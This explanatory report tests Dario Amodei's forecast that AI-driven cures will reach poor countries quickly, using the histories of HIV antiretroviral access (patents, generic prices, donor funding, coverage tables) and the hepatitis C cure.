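# Who gets the benefits of medical breakthroughs made with AI: evidence from past medicines

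## How a new medicine reaches patients, and the forecast for AI

Access to medicines is the branch of health policy concerned with whether people can get the drugs and vaccines they need. Companies have usually launched new medicines first in rich countries, where insurers and governments can pay high prices, and poorer countries have got them later, sometimes decades later. Some people who study this gap blame patents and prices, while others blame small health budgets and clinics that lack staff or stock. The dispute now matters for AI because leaders of AI companies forecast many cures within about a decade, and one of them has predicted when those cures will reach the poorest countries.

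### The forecast

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and is cheap enough to run as millions of copies. He expects it to lead to reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, and cures for most genetic disease.

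Later in the essay he asks who would benefit. He guesses that a good part of the health gains from AI, "maybe 50%", could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, a timeline he calls reasonable. He suggests a goal of making the developing world substantially healthier by then than the developed world is today, even if it still lags behind.

The years in the forecast count from the arrival of powerful AI. In January 2026 Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which would put the deadline between 2032 and 2038. He has since repeated the part about cures. Mion (2026) reported one such statement in September in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In November he made the prediction again in Anthropic's video pitching its share offering to investors, this time for cancer, Alzheimer's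 disease, heart disease and mental illness, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026).

Amodei's "maybe 50%" could mean that half of the new treatments reach poor countries, that half of the patients there get each treatment, or that poor countries get half of the possible gain in health. He does not say which, but all three depend on how many sick people get treated.

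He is optimistic partly because top-down campaigns have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio and guinea worm. Epidemiological modelling helped those campaigns, and he expects AI to improve both the modelling and the logistics of distribution. As an early donor to GiveWell, which rates charities, he learned that some health charities achieve far more than others, and he hopes AI-assisted ones will do better still. New products may also be easier to distribute. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would spare health workers from treating every new infection, and genetic changes to mosquitoes might remove the need to treat people individually.

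Amodei also claims in the essay that markets bring down the price of valuable technologies, but he is discussing inequality within countries, mainly rich ones, where he thinks markets work better. His example for Africa is the cell phone, which spread without philanthropy. Phones are a weak comparison for medicines because rival firms sell similar phones, while a new drug often has only one legal seller for years.

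The forecast also relies heavily on Amodei's claim that medicines are cumbersome to develop but that "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used". This is broadly true in rich countries. The history of past medicines can help us judge whether new ones also reach patients in poor countries, and how quickly.

He is less confident that AI can fix inequality than that it can invent things, because economies involve "constraints from humans", including corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments. He says getting to 50% would take "a huge effort" in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy, with help from AI developers and policymakers. That condition makes the forecast hard to test, since anyone could blame a miss on a lack of effort. But several earlier medicines did get a huge effort, so their histories offer a fair comparison.

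### From discovery to patient

A candidate medicine first has to pass trials in people, usually a small one for safety and then larger ones that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Amodei attributes much of the slowness to drugs that barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life, researchers need a very large study to tell the benefit from chance. Drugs with big effects move faster, and he thinks they could take about a year from start to finish.

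If the trials succeed, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, for approval to sell the medicine. That approval applies only in the regulator's own jurisdiction. To sell the medicine in Kenya or Bolivia, the company normally has to register it with the authorities there, and a company that expects few sales in a country has little reason to hurry.

Someone then has to pay for the medicine. In poor countries, that may be the health ministry, a foreign donor or the patient's family. The Center for Global Development (CGD) reports in *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* that governments in low-income countries spend $17 per person a year on health, while an essential package of care costs an estimated $79. Such budgets leave almost no room for new products. If one person in ten needed a medicine that cost $170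 a year, buying it would use up the entire $17 per person.

Patients may not benefit from a medicine even after it has been bought. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* (Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health (RMNCH) and other care. People with HIV or high blood pressure may feel well and never seek a test. The clinic may be too far away, closed, out of stock, or short of trained staff or running water. A health worker may see the patient but not give the treatment, or give it incorrectly. When treatment continues at home, some patients stop taking it, a problem known as poor adherence.

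### Why coverage is a product

Coverage is the share of people needing a treatment or vaccine who get it. Only people who get through one step can reach the next, so coverage equals the shares who get through each step multiplied together.

Suppose a disease has 1,000 patients and a good cure, and 80% of the patients (800) live within reach of a clinic that stocks the cure. Staff diagnose 70% of those 800, or 560 people. Of the people diagnosed, 60% (336) can afford the cure and start it, and 60% of those who start (about 202) take it as prescribed.

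0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.20

None of the four figures looks disastrous, yet four in five patients go without. If a donor paid for the cure, so that everyone with a diagnosis started it, coverage would rise to 34%, which is a large gain but still leaves out two-thirds of patients. Coverage also cannot exceed the lowest of the four figures, so if only 60% of patients take the medicine properly, it can reach at most 60% even if every other step works perfectly. For half of all patients to be treated, four equally good steps would each have to work for 84% of the people who reach them.

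Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace the idea behind this arithmetic to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, and the use of conditional probabilities to a Canadian team led by Peter Tugwell in 1985. In the studies they reviewed, often fewer than 20% of the people in need benefited, even from interventions that worked more than 80% of the time in trials. Theirs is a narrative review of papers they selected, so the 20% figure is an illustration, not a global average. Amouzou and colleagues compared 32 papers on mothers' and children's care and found average gaps of 10 to 38 percentage points between the share of people who received a service and the share who received it to a proper standard. In later work, Tugwell's team showed that these losses are greater among the poorest.

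Karim and de Savigny also cite a conclusion from the early 1990s that repairing one or two steps has little effect on the final result. This is true when the losses are spread fairly evenly, but not when one step is close to zero. If only 2% of diagnosed patients in the example could afford the cure, coverage would be 0.7%, and raising that share to 60% would multiply coverage thirtyfold. So a price cut can increase coverage greatly or hardly at all. Much of the disagreement between people who blame patents and people who blame health systems is about which step is lowest for a given medicine in a given year.

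### Patents and the price of a new medicine

A patent is a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It does not give permission to sell a medicine, which must still pass its trials and win approval, as the World Trade Organization's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) makes clear. The right to exclude competitors lets a company charge far more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more dose or course.

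Suppose a course of a new medicine costs $10 to make. A hundred patients in a rich country would pay up to $1,000 each, and a thousand in a poor country would pay up to $50 each. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it earns $99,000 after production costs by charging $1,000, and only $44,000 by charging $50. So it charges $1,000, and the thousand poorer patients go without, although each would have paid up to five times what the course costs to make.

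The price of a patented drug can be far above what it costs to produce. In 2008 the Thai government allowed other manufacturers to supply generic copies of letrozole, a patented breast cancer drug. The price of a pill fell from $7.35 to about $0.20, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* (Bognar, Bychkovsky and Lopes, 2016). A generic company has to cover its own costs, so 20 cents is a rough upper limit on what a pill costs to produce.

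The first argument for patents is that they help inventors recover the cost of research. Finding and testing medicines, including those that fail, is expensive, while copying one is usually cheap. If competitors could sell the $10 course from the first day, its price would drop towards $10 and the inventor would never recover the research money. Investors would expect this and fund fewer new drugs. To get a patent, inventors must also publish how their invention works, and anyone may use it once the patent ends.

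The case against them is that they exclude the thousand patients in the example, which pays for no research because the company sells those patients nothing. Bognar and colleagues report that more than 80% of the financial gains from cancer drugs come from high-income countries, which suggests that cheap copies in poor countries would do little harm to the incentive for research. They also cite an observational study in which companies subject to government-imposed licences kept patenting new medicines at the same rate. Such licences have been rare, though, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen if governments used them routinely.

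The argument changes for diseases found mainly in poor countries, because without rich buyers a monopoly earns too little to fund the research. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, pointed to the need for other incentives for such diseases when he launched a joint study with two UN agencies. "Innovation without effective access offers scant public health benefit," he said, as quoted in IP-Watch's *WHO, WTO, WIPO provide policymakers policy options for public health* (2013).

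### The rules on patents, and two ways of buying

Until 1995, countries largely made their own patent rules. Bognar and colleagues note that more than 40 countries gave no patent protection to pharmaceutical products, and that many developing countries that did gave only five to seven years. TRIPS, the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, changed this by requiring most members to grant patents on medicines that last at least 20 years from the date of application. Developing countries had until 2005 to comply. The least developed countries, a UN category of very poor states, need not grant or enforce such patents until 2033.

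That exemption is of limited use because few of the countries that have it also have factories able to make the drugs, so they depend on manufacturers elsewhere. Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the drug industry, argues that the 2005 deadline removed generic competition for new medicines by closing off production in the countries that had supplied generics.

Past medicines often became cheap when their patents ran out. Because the patent term is 20 years, a company that files a patent on a drug discovered after powerful AI arrives will normally still hold it when the ten years in Amodei's timetable are over. Low prices within that time would have to come about in some other way.

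In November 2001, at the height of the dispute over HIV drugs, WTO members adopted the *Doha Declaration* on TRIPS and public health. Ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not" stop governments from acting to protect their people's health. They affirmed that each country may grant compulsory licences, choose the grounds for them and decide what counts as a national emergency. TRIPS already contained these flexibilities, and Syam, Munoz and colleagues (2021), in *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*, regard reaffirming them as the declaration's main contribution.

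A voluntary licence is a patent holder's permission for other companies to make a medicine, often in return for a royalty. The patent holder decides which countries those companies may supply, and patients elsewhere get no benefit from the licence.

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or import a medicine without the patent holder's consent. Normally the applicant must first have tried and failed to get a voluntary licence on reasonable terms, but governments can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The patent holder still receives payment and can keep selling the medicine. Production under a compulsory licence must mainly supply the home market. Countries without drug factories could not produce medicines this way, so in 2003 WTO members agreed to let manufacturers export to them under special conditions.

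Governments have used these powers sparingly. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Ellen 't Hoen of the group Medicines Law & Policy found 34 instances of compulsory licensing by 24 countries, and 48 of governments using patents for their own purposes. In Thailand, 8,916 additional patients received letrozole within five years of its arrival in the public health system, according to Bognar and colleagues. But legal objections from patent holders made generic suppliers nervous and delayed the Thai imports by a year. Some governments also fear retaliation. After Egypt issued a compulsory licence for sildenafil in 2002, Pfizer said it would rethink its investments there, although Bognar and colleagues consider such pressure unusual.

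Tiered pricing means selling the same product at different prices in countries with different incomes. In the invented example above, a company that charged $1,000 in the rich country and $50 in the poor one would treat everybody and earn $139,000, more than at any single price. Companies hold back partly because traders may buy the product in the poor country and resell it in the rich one. Companies that do use tiered pricing also don't have to set the lower price near marginal cost. Bognar and colleagues found that the 2011 prices of several widely used cancer drugs varied little between Southeast Asian countries, even where average incomes differed threefold or more.

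Pooled procurement means one purchaser buys for many countries. The Global Fund does this for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines, does it with the UN children's agency UNICEF. A small country ordering alone has little bargaining power. A large joint order backed by donor money gives manufacturers a reason to expand production and accept a lower profit margin. Pooled procurement affects price and purchasing, but it doesn't improve diagnosis or whether patients take their medicine as prescribed.

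### Diffusion lag and coverage

Coverage and diffusion lag can be used to compare past medicines with Amodei's forecast. Diffusion lag is the number of years between a product's first approval anywhere and a stated level of coverage in poorer countries. The level matters because a first shipment may reach one hospital in a country's capital many years before half of the country's patients are treated.

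Read as a coverage target, the forecast implies about 50% coverage within 5 to 10 years, counting from before the medicine is discovered. If discovery, trials and approval took three years, a ten-year window would leave seven to reach half coverage. A diffusion lag of ten years to half coverage is therefore a lenient standard, and a past medicine that took longer would count against the forecast.

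Coverage figures can also mislead. The number of doses shipped can differ from the number of people treated, and when doctors widen the definition of who needs a drug, coverage falls even though nobody has lost treatment. The choice of countries can matter even more. Low- and middle-income countries, which are all those the World Bank classifies below high income, include Brazil and India as well as Malawi. Average coverage across all of them can pass 50% while coverage in the poorest countries, which Amodei's sentence is about, remains far lower.

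## HIV treatment, 1996 to 2026

Activists, generic drug manufacturers, donors and governments have worked for more than 25 years to expand access to HIV treatment, which is the kind of "huge effort" that Amodei says his forecast depends on. UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV and AIDS, has published patient numbers for most of that time.

Modern HIV treatment dates from 1996, when doctors in rich countries began giving patients three antiretroviral drugs at once. HIV mutates quickly enough to become resistant to one drug, but rarely to three at once. The drugs suppress the virus but don't clear it from the body, so patients take them for life. As long as they do, they can expect to stay well, and once the virus is undetectable in their blood, they don't pass it to sexual partners.

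The companies that first brought these HIV drugs to market charged between $10,000 and $15,000 per patient per year, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* (Beck, Mandalia and colleagues, 2019). About 90% of people with HIV lived in low- and middle-income countries, where hardly any patient or health ministry could pay that much.

### How the price fell

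On 7 February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic three-drug treatment to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. The same combination cost about $10,400 in the United States, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). Some brand-name manufacturers had already given discounts to a few African countries under a scheme run with UNAIDS, but Senegal was still paying between $1,008 and $1,821, and the companies would not disclose what they charged Uganda and Rwanda.

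Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues tracked the offers for MSF in *Accessing ARVs* (2001). For the combination of stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, the originators' lowest price anywhere fell from $10,439 in mid-2000 to $712 in August 2001, while generic offers fell from $800 to $287 over roughly the same period. The originators made their steepest cuts just as Indian competitors appeared. MSF was campaigning for generics, but it let the companies check the figures.

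The originator companies attached conditions to their discounts. GlaxoSmithKline limited its lowest prices to the least developed countries, sub-Saharan Africa and members of the UNAIDS scheme, and to buyers who would not resell at a profit. Merck used tiered pricing, charging $500 a year for efavirenz in the poorest countries and those with severe epidemics, but $920 in somewhat richer countries where fewer than 1% of adults had HIV. Generic companies usually set no such limits.

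However, a generic drug with one maker and few buyers can cost more than a discounted original. Abbott sold ritonavir for $650 a year when the only Indian generic on offer cost $3,504. Three Indian companies competed to sell lamivudine, and the lowest generic price was $91, compared with GlaxoSmithKline's $234.

Purchase prices took time to fall to the level of the lowest offers. UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) puts the cost in low- and middle-income countries at about $1,200 a year in 2003, well above the best offers of 2001, probably because many countries still bought from originators and manufacturers' offers left out later mark-ups. Some governments turned to generics early. According to Ford's *The past, present and future of affordable antiretroviral therapy in Africa*, Zambia decided in 2002 to import Indian generics when the originators' versions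 cost more than three times as much, despite a dispute over whether the copies were safe, effective and legal.

By 2018 most combination pills containing tenofovir, a newer drug with fewer side effects than stavudine, cost under $100 a year in sub-Saharan Africa. The current standard treatment combines tenofovir and lamivudine with dolutegravir. In 2019 Beck and colleagues listed it at $83 a year from generic companies and $482 from the companies that developed the drugs. Even the higher price, which those companies charged poorer countries, was about a twentieth of the 1990s level.

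### Why it fell

Cipla could make the drugs because India's Patents Act of 1970 did not allow patents on medicines as products. By 2001, Indian companies had spent three decades copying foreign drugs for the home market, and they had the factories and chemists to make them for export too. India still makes about 80% of the generic HIV drugs that low- and middle-income countries buy.

The absence of a patent alone did not bring the price down to $350. Brazil also made HIV drugs that had no patent there, and its three-drug combination cost $2,767 in 2000. But Brazil's large orders for active ingredients, the chemicals in a pill that act against the virus, helped Indian suppliers produce them in bulk. These ingredients account for 60 to 80% of the cost of an HIV medicine. As orders grew, the price of tenofovir's active ingredient fell from $3,000 a kilogram in 2005 to $180 in 2015.

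Competition between generic companies also affected prices. Beck and colleagues cite a study of 1,120 generic drugs in the United States between 2008 and 2013, in which prices rose 47% for drugs with a single maker and fell 32% for those with four. The Indian offers for ritonavir and lamivudine fit the same pattern, though in a different market.

Cipla and its rivals also combined stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine in one pill, known as a fixed-dose combination. This gave patients fewer pills to take and clinics fewer products to keep in stock. A different originator company sold each of the three drugs, so none could offer the combined pill without the other two.

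Activists made it harder for companies to defend their patents in poor countries. In February 1998, South Africa's drug industry association and 39 multinational companies sued the government over a new medicines law. The law promoted generic substitution and open pricing, and allowed parallel imports, meaning imports of a patented medicine from a country where its maker charges less. The companies argued that the law violated TRIPS and the South African constitution. At the international AIDS conference in Durban in July 2000, activists, doctors and scientists demanded treatment for poor countries. The lawsuit caused a public outcry, which grew when people learned that the law's most disputed section drew on a text by a WIPO expert committee. The companies dropped the lawsuit in April 2001.

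WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration seven months later. Between 2001 and 2016, 28 of the WTO's 34 least developed members used it to set patents aside when they bought HIV drugs. That gave purchasing agencies some assurance that nobody would sue them. Governments have used such powers more readily for HIV than for other diseases, and Beck and colleagues attribute the difference partly to political pressure from the United States and the European Union.

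In 2005 India changed its law to comply with TRIPS and began examining the medicine patent applications that companies had filed since 1995. It kept strict standards and let outsiders object before the patent office granted a patent. Generic companies and patient groups used that right to protect supplies of tenofovir and other medicines. But companies have since patented more of their newer medicines in India. For most drugs discovered now, a generic company there would need a voluntary or compulsory licence to do what Cipla did in 2001.

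The Medicines Patent Pool negotiates voluntary licences with patent holders and passes the rights on to several generic companies, which compete with one another in an agreed list of countries. Unitaid, an international body that finances work on drug and diagnostics markets, set it up in 2010. In its first five years, the pool signed licences with nine patent holders for 17 medicines, all but one of them for HIV. Twenty generic manufacturers joined and supplied 14.6 million patient-years of treatment (one patient-year is enough to treat one person for a year).

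The Medicines Patent Pool's licences for adult HIV drugs covered countries that were home to 87 to 91% of the adults living with HIV in low- and middle-income countries. For children's versions, the share was up to 99% of children with HIV. Patients in countries outside the licences depend on what their government can negotiate, although these countries can sometimes import from the pool's manufacturers if they issue a compulsory licence.

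Pooled orders still lower the price of first-line treatment, the combination most patients start on. UNAIDS (2026) finds that international purchasing channels pay less for it on average than countries buying with their own money. Prices for second-line drugs, which patients need when the first combination stops working, rise sharply with a country's income.

### Who paid, and what a low price could not do

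When MSF announced Cipla's offer, it also asked donors to pay for drugs and treatment programmes, and UN agencies to help with buying and distribution, because it did not expect the price alone to get people treated. At the end of 2002, nearly two years later, only about 300,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were getting treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV/AIDS Response* (2011). Worldwide, 29.5 million people had HIV.

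Cost was the most obvious obstacle. A year of drugs cost $350, about 20 times the $17 per person that governments in low-income countries now spend on all health care. Patients would also need the drugs for the rest of their lives, so a health ministry that started treating someone would have to keep paying every year.

Foreign donors took on much of the cost of HIV treatment in poorer countries. UN members agreed in 2001 to create a fund, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002. It gives grants to programmes that countries design themselves and ties further payments to results. In 2003 the US government announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), with $15 billion over five years, then the largest commitment to a single disease. In 2008 the United States renewed it with up to $48 billion, which also covered tuberculosis and malaria.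 By 2006 France, Brazil and three other countries had agreed to set up Unitaid, using money from a levy on airline tickets.

Total spending on HIV in low- and middle-income countries rose from $5.1 billion in 2000 to $16.6 billion in 2010, in 2019 dollars, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2021). Low drug prices allowed that money to treat many more patients. With the $10,400 once needed to treat one patient, a donor could buy generics for about 30 patients at $350 each, or for 125 at $83 each.

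Even with money and cheap drugs, programmes had to find patients and provide places to treat them. In December 2003 the World Health Organization and UNAIDS set a target of treating 3 million people in low- and middle-income countries by the end of 2005. By then 1.3 million people were being treated, and the number reached about 3 million two years later.

In 2005, health services in those countries tested 8% of pregnant women for HIV. By 2010 they tested 35%, but most people with HIV there still didn't know they had it. The number of clinics and hospitals offering treatment nearly tripled, from 7,700 in 2007 to 22,400 in 2010.

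Health workers were scarce, so programmes simplified the care. They gave most patients the same drugs, cut back on laboratory monitoring and moved some of the doctors' work to other staff. Many programmes still lost 20% or more of their patients within a year of starting them on treatment.

South Africa had the largest gap between the availability of cheap drugs and the number of people treated. The Bay Area Reporter quoted Michel Sidibé, then head of UNAIDS, as saying in 2017 that only 90 people there had been on treatment in 2000. His figure probably leaves out patients who paid privately. The government had defended its right to cheaper medicines in court, but President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed public treatment for years. By 2017 South Africa had the largest treatment programme in the world, with more than 4 million patients.

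### Coverage year by year

UNAIDS models its coverage figures from country reports and revises the whole series every year (Our World in Data, 2026). The table therefore gives each year's figure from an edition published fairly soon after that year, and the 2026 revision beside it where one exists.

| End of year | People treated (millions) | People with HIV (millions) | Coverage | Coverage as revised in 2026 |
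|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.3 | 29.5 | 1% | |
| 2003 | 0.4 | 30.2 | 1% | |
| 2004 | 0.7 | 30.7 | 2% | |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 31.0 | 4% | |
| 2006 | 2.0 | 31.4 | 6% | |
| 2007 | 3.0 | 31.8 | 9% | |
| 2008 | 4.1 | 32.3 | 13% | |
| 2009 | 5.3 | 32.9 | 16% | |
| 2010 | 7.5 | 33.3 | 23% | 24% |
| 2011 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 27% | |
| 2012 | 11.0 | 34.5 | 32% | |
| 2013 | 13.0 | 35.2 | 37% | |
| 2014 | 15.0 | 35.9 | 42% | |
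| 2015 | 17.0 | 36.7 | 46% | 47% |
| 2016 | 19.5 | 36.7 | 53% | |
| 2017 | 21.5 | 35.9 | 60% | |
| 2018 | 23.1 | 36.6 | 63% | |
| 2019 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 69% | |
| 2020 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 73% | 68% |
| 2021 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 75% | |
| 2022 | 29.8 | 39.0 | 76% | |
| 2023 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 77% | |
| 2024 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 77% | 77% |
| 2025 | 32.1 | 41.0 | 78% | 78% |

The rows up to 2009 use UNAIDS's 2011 report. They slightly understate coverage in low- and middle-income countries, because the number of patients in those countries is divided by the number of people with HIV worldwide. From 2010, all figures are worldwide. Those for 2010 to 2015 come from UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2016), those for 2016 from the 2017 edition, and those for 2017 to 2020 from the 2021 edition. The 2021 and 2022 figures are UNAIDS numbers republished by the Global Equality Caucus and Modern Ghana. The last three rows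 come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. The number of people with HIV appears to fall between 2016 and 2017 only because the two figures come from different editions. All the figures are uncertain. For example, UNAIDS's estimate of 78% for 2025 has a range of 59 to 94%.

Coverage first passed 50% in 2016, 15 years after Cipla's offer. The diffusion lag, measured from the start of combination therapy, was therefore 20 years. The 2026 revision suggests about the same date, with coverage at 47% in 2015 and 68% in 2020.

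Rich countries hardly affect global coverage because they have so few of the patients. Excluding western and central Europe and North America, coverage in 2016 was still 51%. The differences among poorer regions are larger. Eastern and southern Africa, where the epidemic is most severe and donors spent heavily, had reached 54% in 2015. Western and central Africa was at 28% that year and 35% in 2016, so it took at least 21 years to reach 50%.

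The lag is shorter if need is defined by the treatment rules of the time. Doctors used to wait until a patient's immune system had weakened before starting treatment, and the World Health Organization recommended treating everyone with HIV only in 2015. In 2011, 54% of eligible people in low- and middle-income countries were getting treatment, the first time a majority had been, according to UNAIDS's *AIDS by the numbers*. That makes the lag 15 years. This is arguably the fairer measure of those programmes, which were following the medical advice of the time, but the lag is still five years longer than the ten-year standard.

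The record is more favourable to Amodei if measured from 2003, when PEPFAR was announced and large-scale funding began. From then, treatment took eight years to reach half of eligible patients and 13 to reach half of everyone with HIV. Donors and manufacturers started seven years late with HIV. If they were ready on the day a drug was approved, it might reach half of eligible patients in about eight years.

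### What the delay cost

The yearly estimates in UNAIDS's 2011 report add up to 18.5 million AIDS deaths from 2002 to 2010. Faster access would not have prevented all of them, since some patients seek care too late and others stop taking their drugs. But UNAIDS estimated that treatment had prevented 2.5 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries since 1995, when coverage was still below 25%. Many more people would probably have survived if treatment programmes had grown a few years earlier.

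The best-known estimate of the harm caused by a delay in HIV treatment is for South Africa. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) compared the treatment the country provided between 2000 and 2005 with what they thought it could have provided. They judged that a feasible programme could have treated 5% of those in need in 2000 and 50% in 2005, partly because neighbouring Botswana and Namibia had done better than that. South Africa actually reached about 23% in 2005.

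The researchers estimated that more than 330,000 lives were lost because patients missed out on treatment. They multiplied the number of these patients by the average years of life that treatment adds, which gave a loss of about 2.2 million years of life. Using a similar calculation for nevirapine, which a mother can take around birth to protect her baby, they estimated that 35,000 babies had caught HIV for lack of the drug, losing another 1.6 million years of life.

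The estimate depends heavily on how much treatment South Africa could have provided each year. If the feasible amount had been only halfway between the assumed and actual amounts, the loss of life from missed treatment would be half as large. South Africa has far more patients than Botswana or Namibia, so it might not have expanded treatment as fast. But the estimate leaves out adults who caught HIV from people whom treatment would have made non-infectious, so the true loss could be larger. It also covers only the harm from one government's policy, at a time when generic drugs were already on offer, so it cannot be used to work out how many people died because of patents or prices.

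### The reversal since 2025

Eastern and southern Africa has about half of all people with HIV. By 2025, 85% of those in the region were on treatment, compared with 80% in western and central Europe and North America, according to UNAIDS. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the poorer region had at least caught up. This is strong evidence that countries with weak health systems can deliver a complicated, lifelong treatment to most patients if somebody pays for it.

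Other regions are further behind, although several are richer. Coverage was 56% in eastern Europe and central Asia, and 53% in the Middle East and North Africa. UNAIDS points to low testing in both regions, and more generally to stigma and to laws that keep people away from clinics.

A few donors supplied much of the money that raised treatment coverage, and they cut it in 2025. International funding for HIV fell 18%, from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). The United States accounted for most of the fall but still supplied 74% of donor government funding. Western and central Africa is especially vulnerable to these cuts because foreign money paid for about 90% of its HIV treatment in 2024, compared with 38% in eastern and southern Africa.

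Despite funding cuts, the number of people on HIV treatment rose by 3% in 2025, a little below the recent average of 4%. It kept rising because governments gave priority to keeping existing patients on their drugs and raised their own HIV spending by 4%. The cuts had a larger effect on the services that find new patients and help them stay in care. In one large donor's programme, HIV testing fell by 22% in countries with high levels of HIV. A survey of 79 community organisations in 47 countries found that support for people living with HIV had halved. UNAIDS expects the full effects of the cuts to appear over the next few years.

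More than 55 countries have reported plans to increase their HIV budgets. By April 2026, 28 had also signed health agreements with the United States that tie continued HIV aid to their own spending and to progress on testing and treatment. But 28 African countries spend more on debt than on health, and some middle-income countries will lose Global Fund support in 2028 and 2029. Countries that leave donor programmes may also lose the lower prices that come with pooled orders.

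Low drug prices have at least made it possible for more governments to take over the cost. In 2019, Beck and colleagues projected what HIV drugs would cost low- and middle-income countries in 2026 if patient numbers kept growing and prices stayed the same. They estimated nearly $5 billion a year for generics and $16.5 billion for the original manufacturers' versions. Total HIV funding in those countries in 2025, including money for testing, staff and prevention, was $17.6 billion.

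About 9 million people with HIV were not on treatment in 2025, roughly half of them in sub-Saharan Africa and a quarter in Asia and the Pacific. About 5 million of them had not been diagnosed, so cheaper pills alone would not reach them. Of all people with HIV, 88% knew they had it, and 89% of those were on treatment, which is 78% of everyone with HIV. The drugs kept the virus at a low level in 95% of patients on treatment, or about 74% of everyone with HIV. Better prevention could reduce the number of people who need treatment, and lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that protects against infection, is now coming into use.

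Children with HIV do much worse than adults. They make up 3% of people living with HIV but about 11% of AIDS deaths. Only 55% of children with HIV were on treatment in 2025, leaving more than 570,000 untreated. Patents are unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the Medicines Patent Pool's licences for children's HIV drugs cover nearly all children with HIV. More children are lost at diagnosis than at any other stage. Only 65% of children with HIV have been diagnosed, compared with 91% of women and 86% of men.

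## The hepatitis C cure

Hepatitis C should have been an easier problem than HIV, because patients don't need lifelong treatment. Since the end of 2013, doctors have been able to cure it with a few months of pills, and the cheapest generic course now costs less than $60. Even so, most people with hepatitis C have never received the drugs.

The hepatitis C virus spreads through blood, mainly by unsafe medical injections and shared needles. Unlike hepatitis B, it has no vaccine. It can damage the liver for decades without symptoms, and some patients eventually develop cirrhosis, which is severe scarring of the liver, or liver cancer. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* that 47 million people had the infection in 2024 and that it killed about 240,000.

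The older treatment, up to 48 weeks of interferon injections, had severe side effects and cured fewer than half of patients. Sofosbuvir, made by the US company Gilead Sciences, belongs to a newer class called direct-acting antivirals, which block proteins the virus needs to copy itself. Taken for 12 weeks with a second drug such as daclatasvir, it cures about 95% of patients. The treatment is easy to use in clinics with little equipment because the pills need no refrigeration and the combination with daclatasvir works against all the main strains, so clinics can skip the laboratory test that identifies the strain.

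### From $84,000 to $60

The US regulator approved sofosbuvir in December 2013, and Gilead set a list price of $84,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,000 a pill. Bognar and colleagues put the production cost at $68 to $136, so the list price was more than 600 times the cost. In *Minimum prices of generic hepatitis C direct acting antivirals fall below US$50*, Hill, Hughes and colleagues (2018) based a later estimate on the export prices of the active ingredients. Their estimate was below $50 per patient cured, including a cent per tablet for making the pills, 35 cents a month for packaging and a 26% profit margin.

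Gilead's price is easier to understand when compared with the price of the older treatment. Rosenthal and Graham (2016), in *Price and affordability of direct-acting antiviral regimens for hepatitis C virus*, calculated that interferon and ribavirin cost $41,758 at list price but cured only 41% of patients with the most common US strain, or about $102,000 per cure. Gilead's combination of sofosbuvir and ledipasvir cost $94,500 and cured 99%, or about $95,000 per cure. Rosenthal and Graham have no doubt that the companies took this comparison into account.

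Large buyers paid less than the list price. After AbbVie launched a rival treatment, US insurers could threaten to switch, and the average discount reached 46%. Sofosbuvir cost $54,000 in Britain, $25,000 in Spain and $900 in Egypt.

Generic versions brought the price down much further. In 2018, Rwanda obtained sofosbuvir and daclatasvir for $60 a course, with advice from the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a charity that helps governments negotiate for medicines. Rwanda's national plan to treat 112,000 people gave manufacturers a large and predictable order. According to CHAI's *Hepatitis C Treatment Market Memo* (2026), buyers who pooled their orders could still get the two drugs for $57 to $75 a course in 2025. Hepatitis C drugs became cheap within five years of approval, far sooner than HIV drugs did.

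### Gilead's licence and the countries it left out

In September 2014, nine months after the US approval, Gilead gave 11 Indian manufacturers a voluntary licence to make sofosbuvir and sell it in 91 countries, later 101. The manufacturers set their own prices and pay Gilead a royalty. In 2015, Bristol-Myers Squibb licensed daclatasvir royalty-free for 112 countries through the Medicines Patent Pool. Its licence also let manufacturers combine the two drugs in one pill, which is now the most widely bought treatment.

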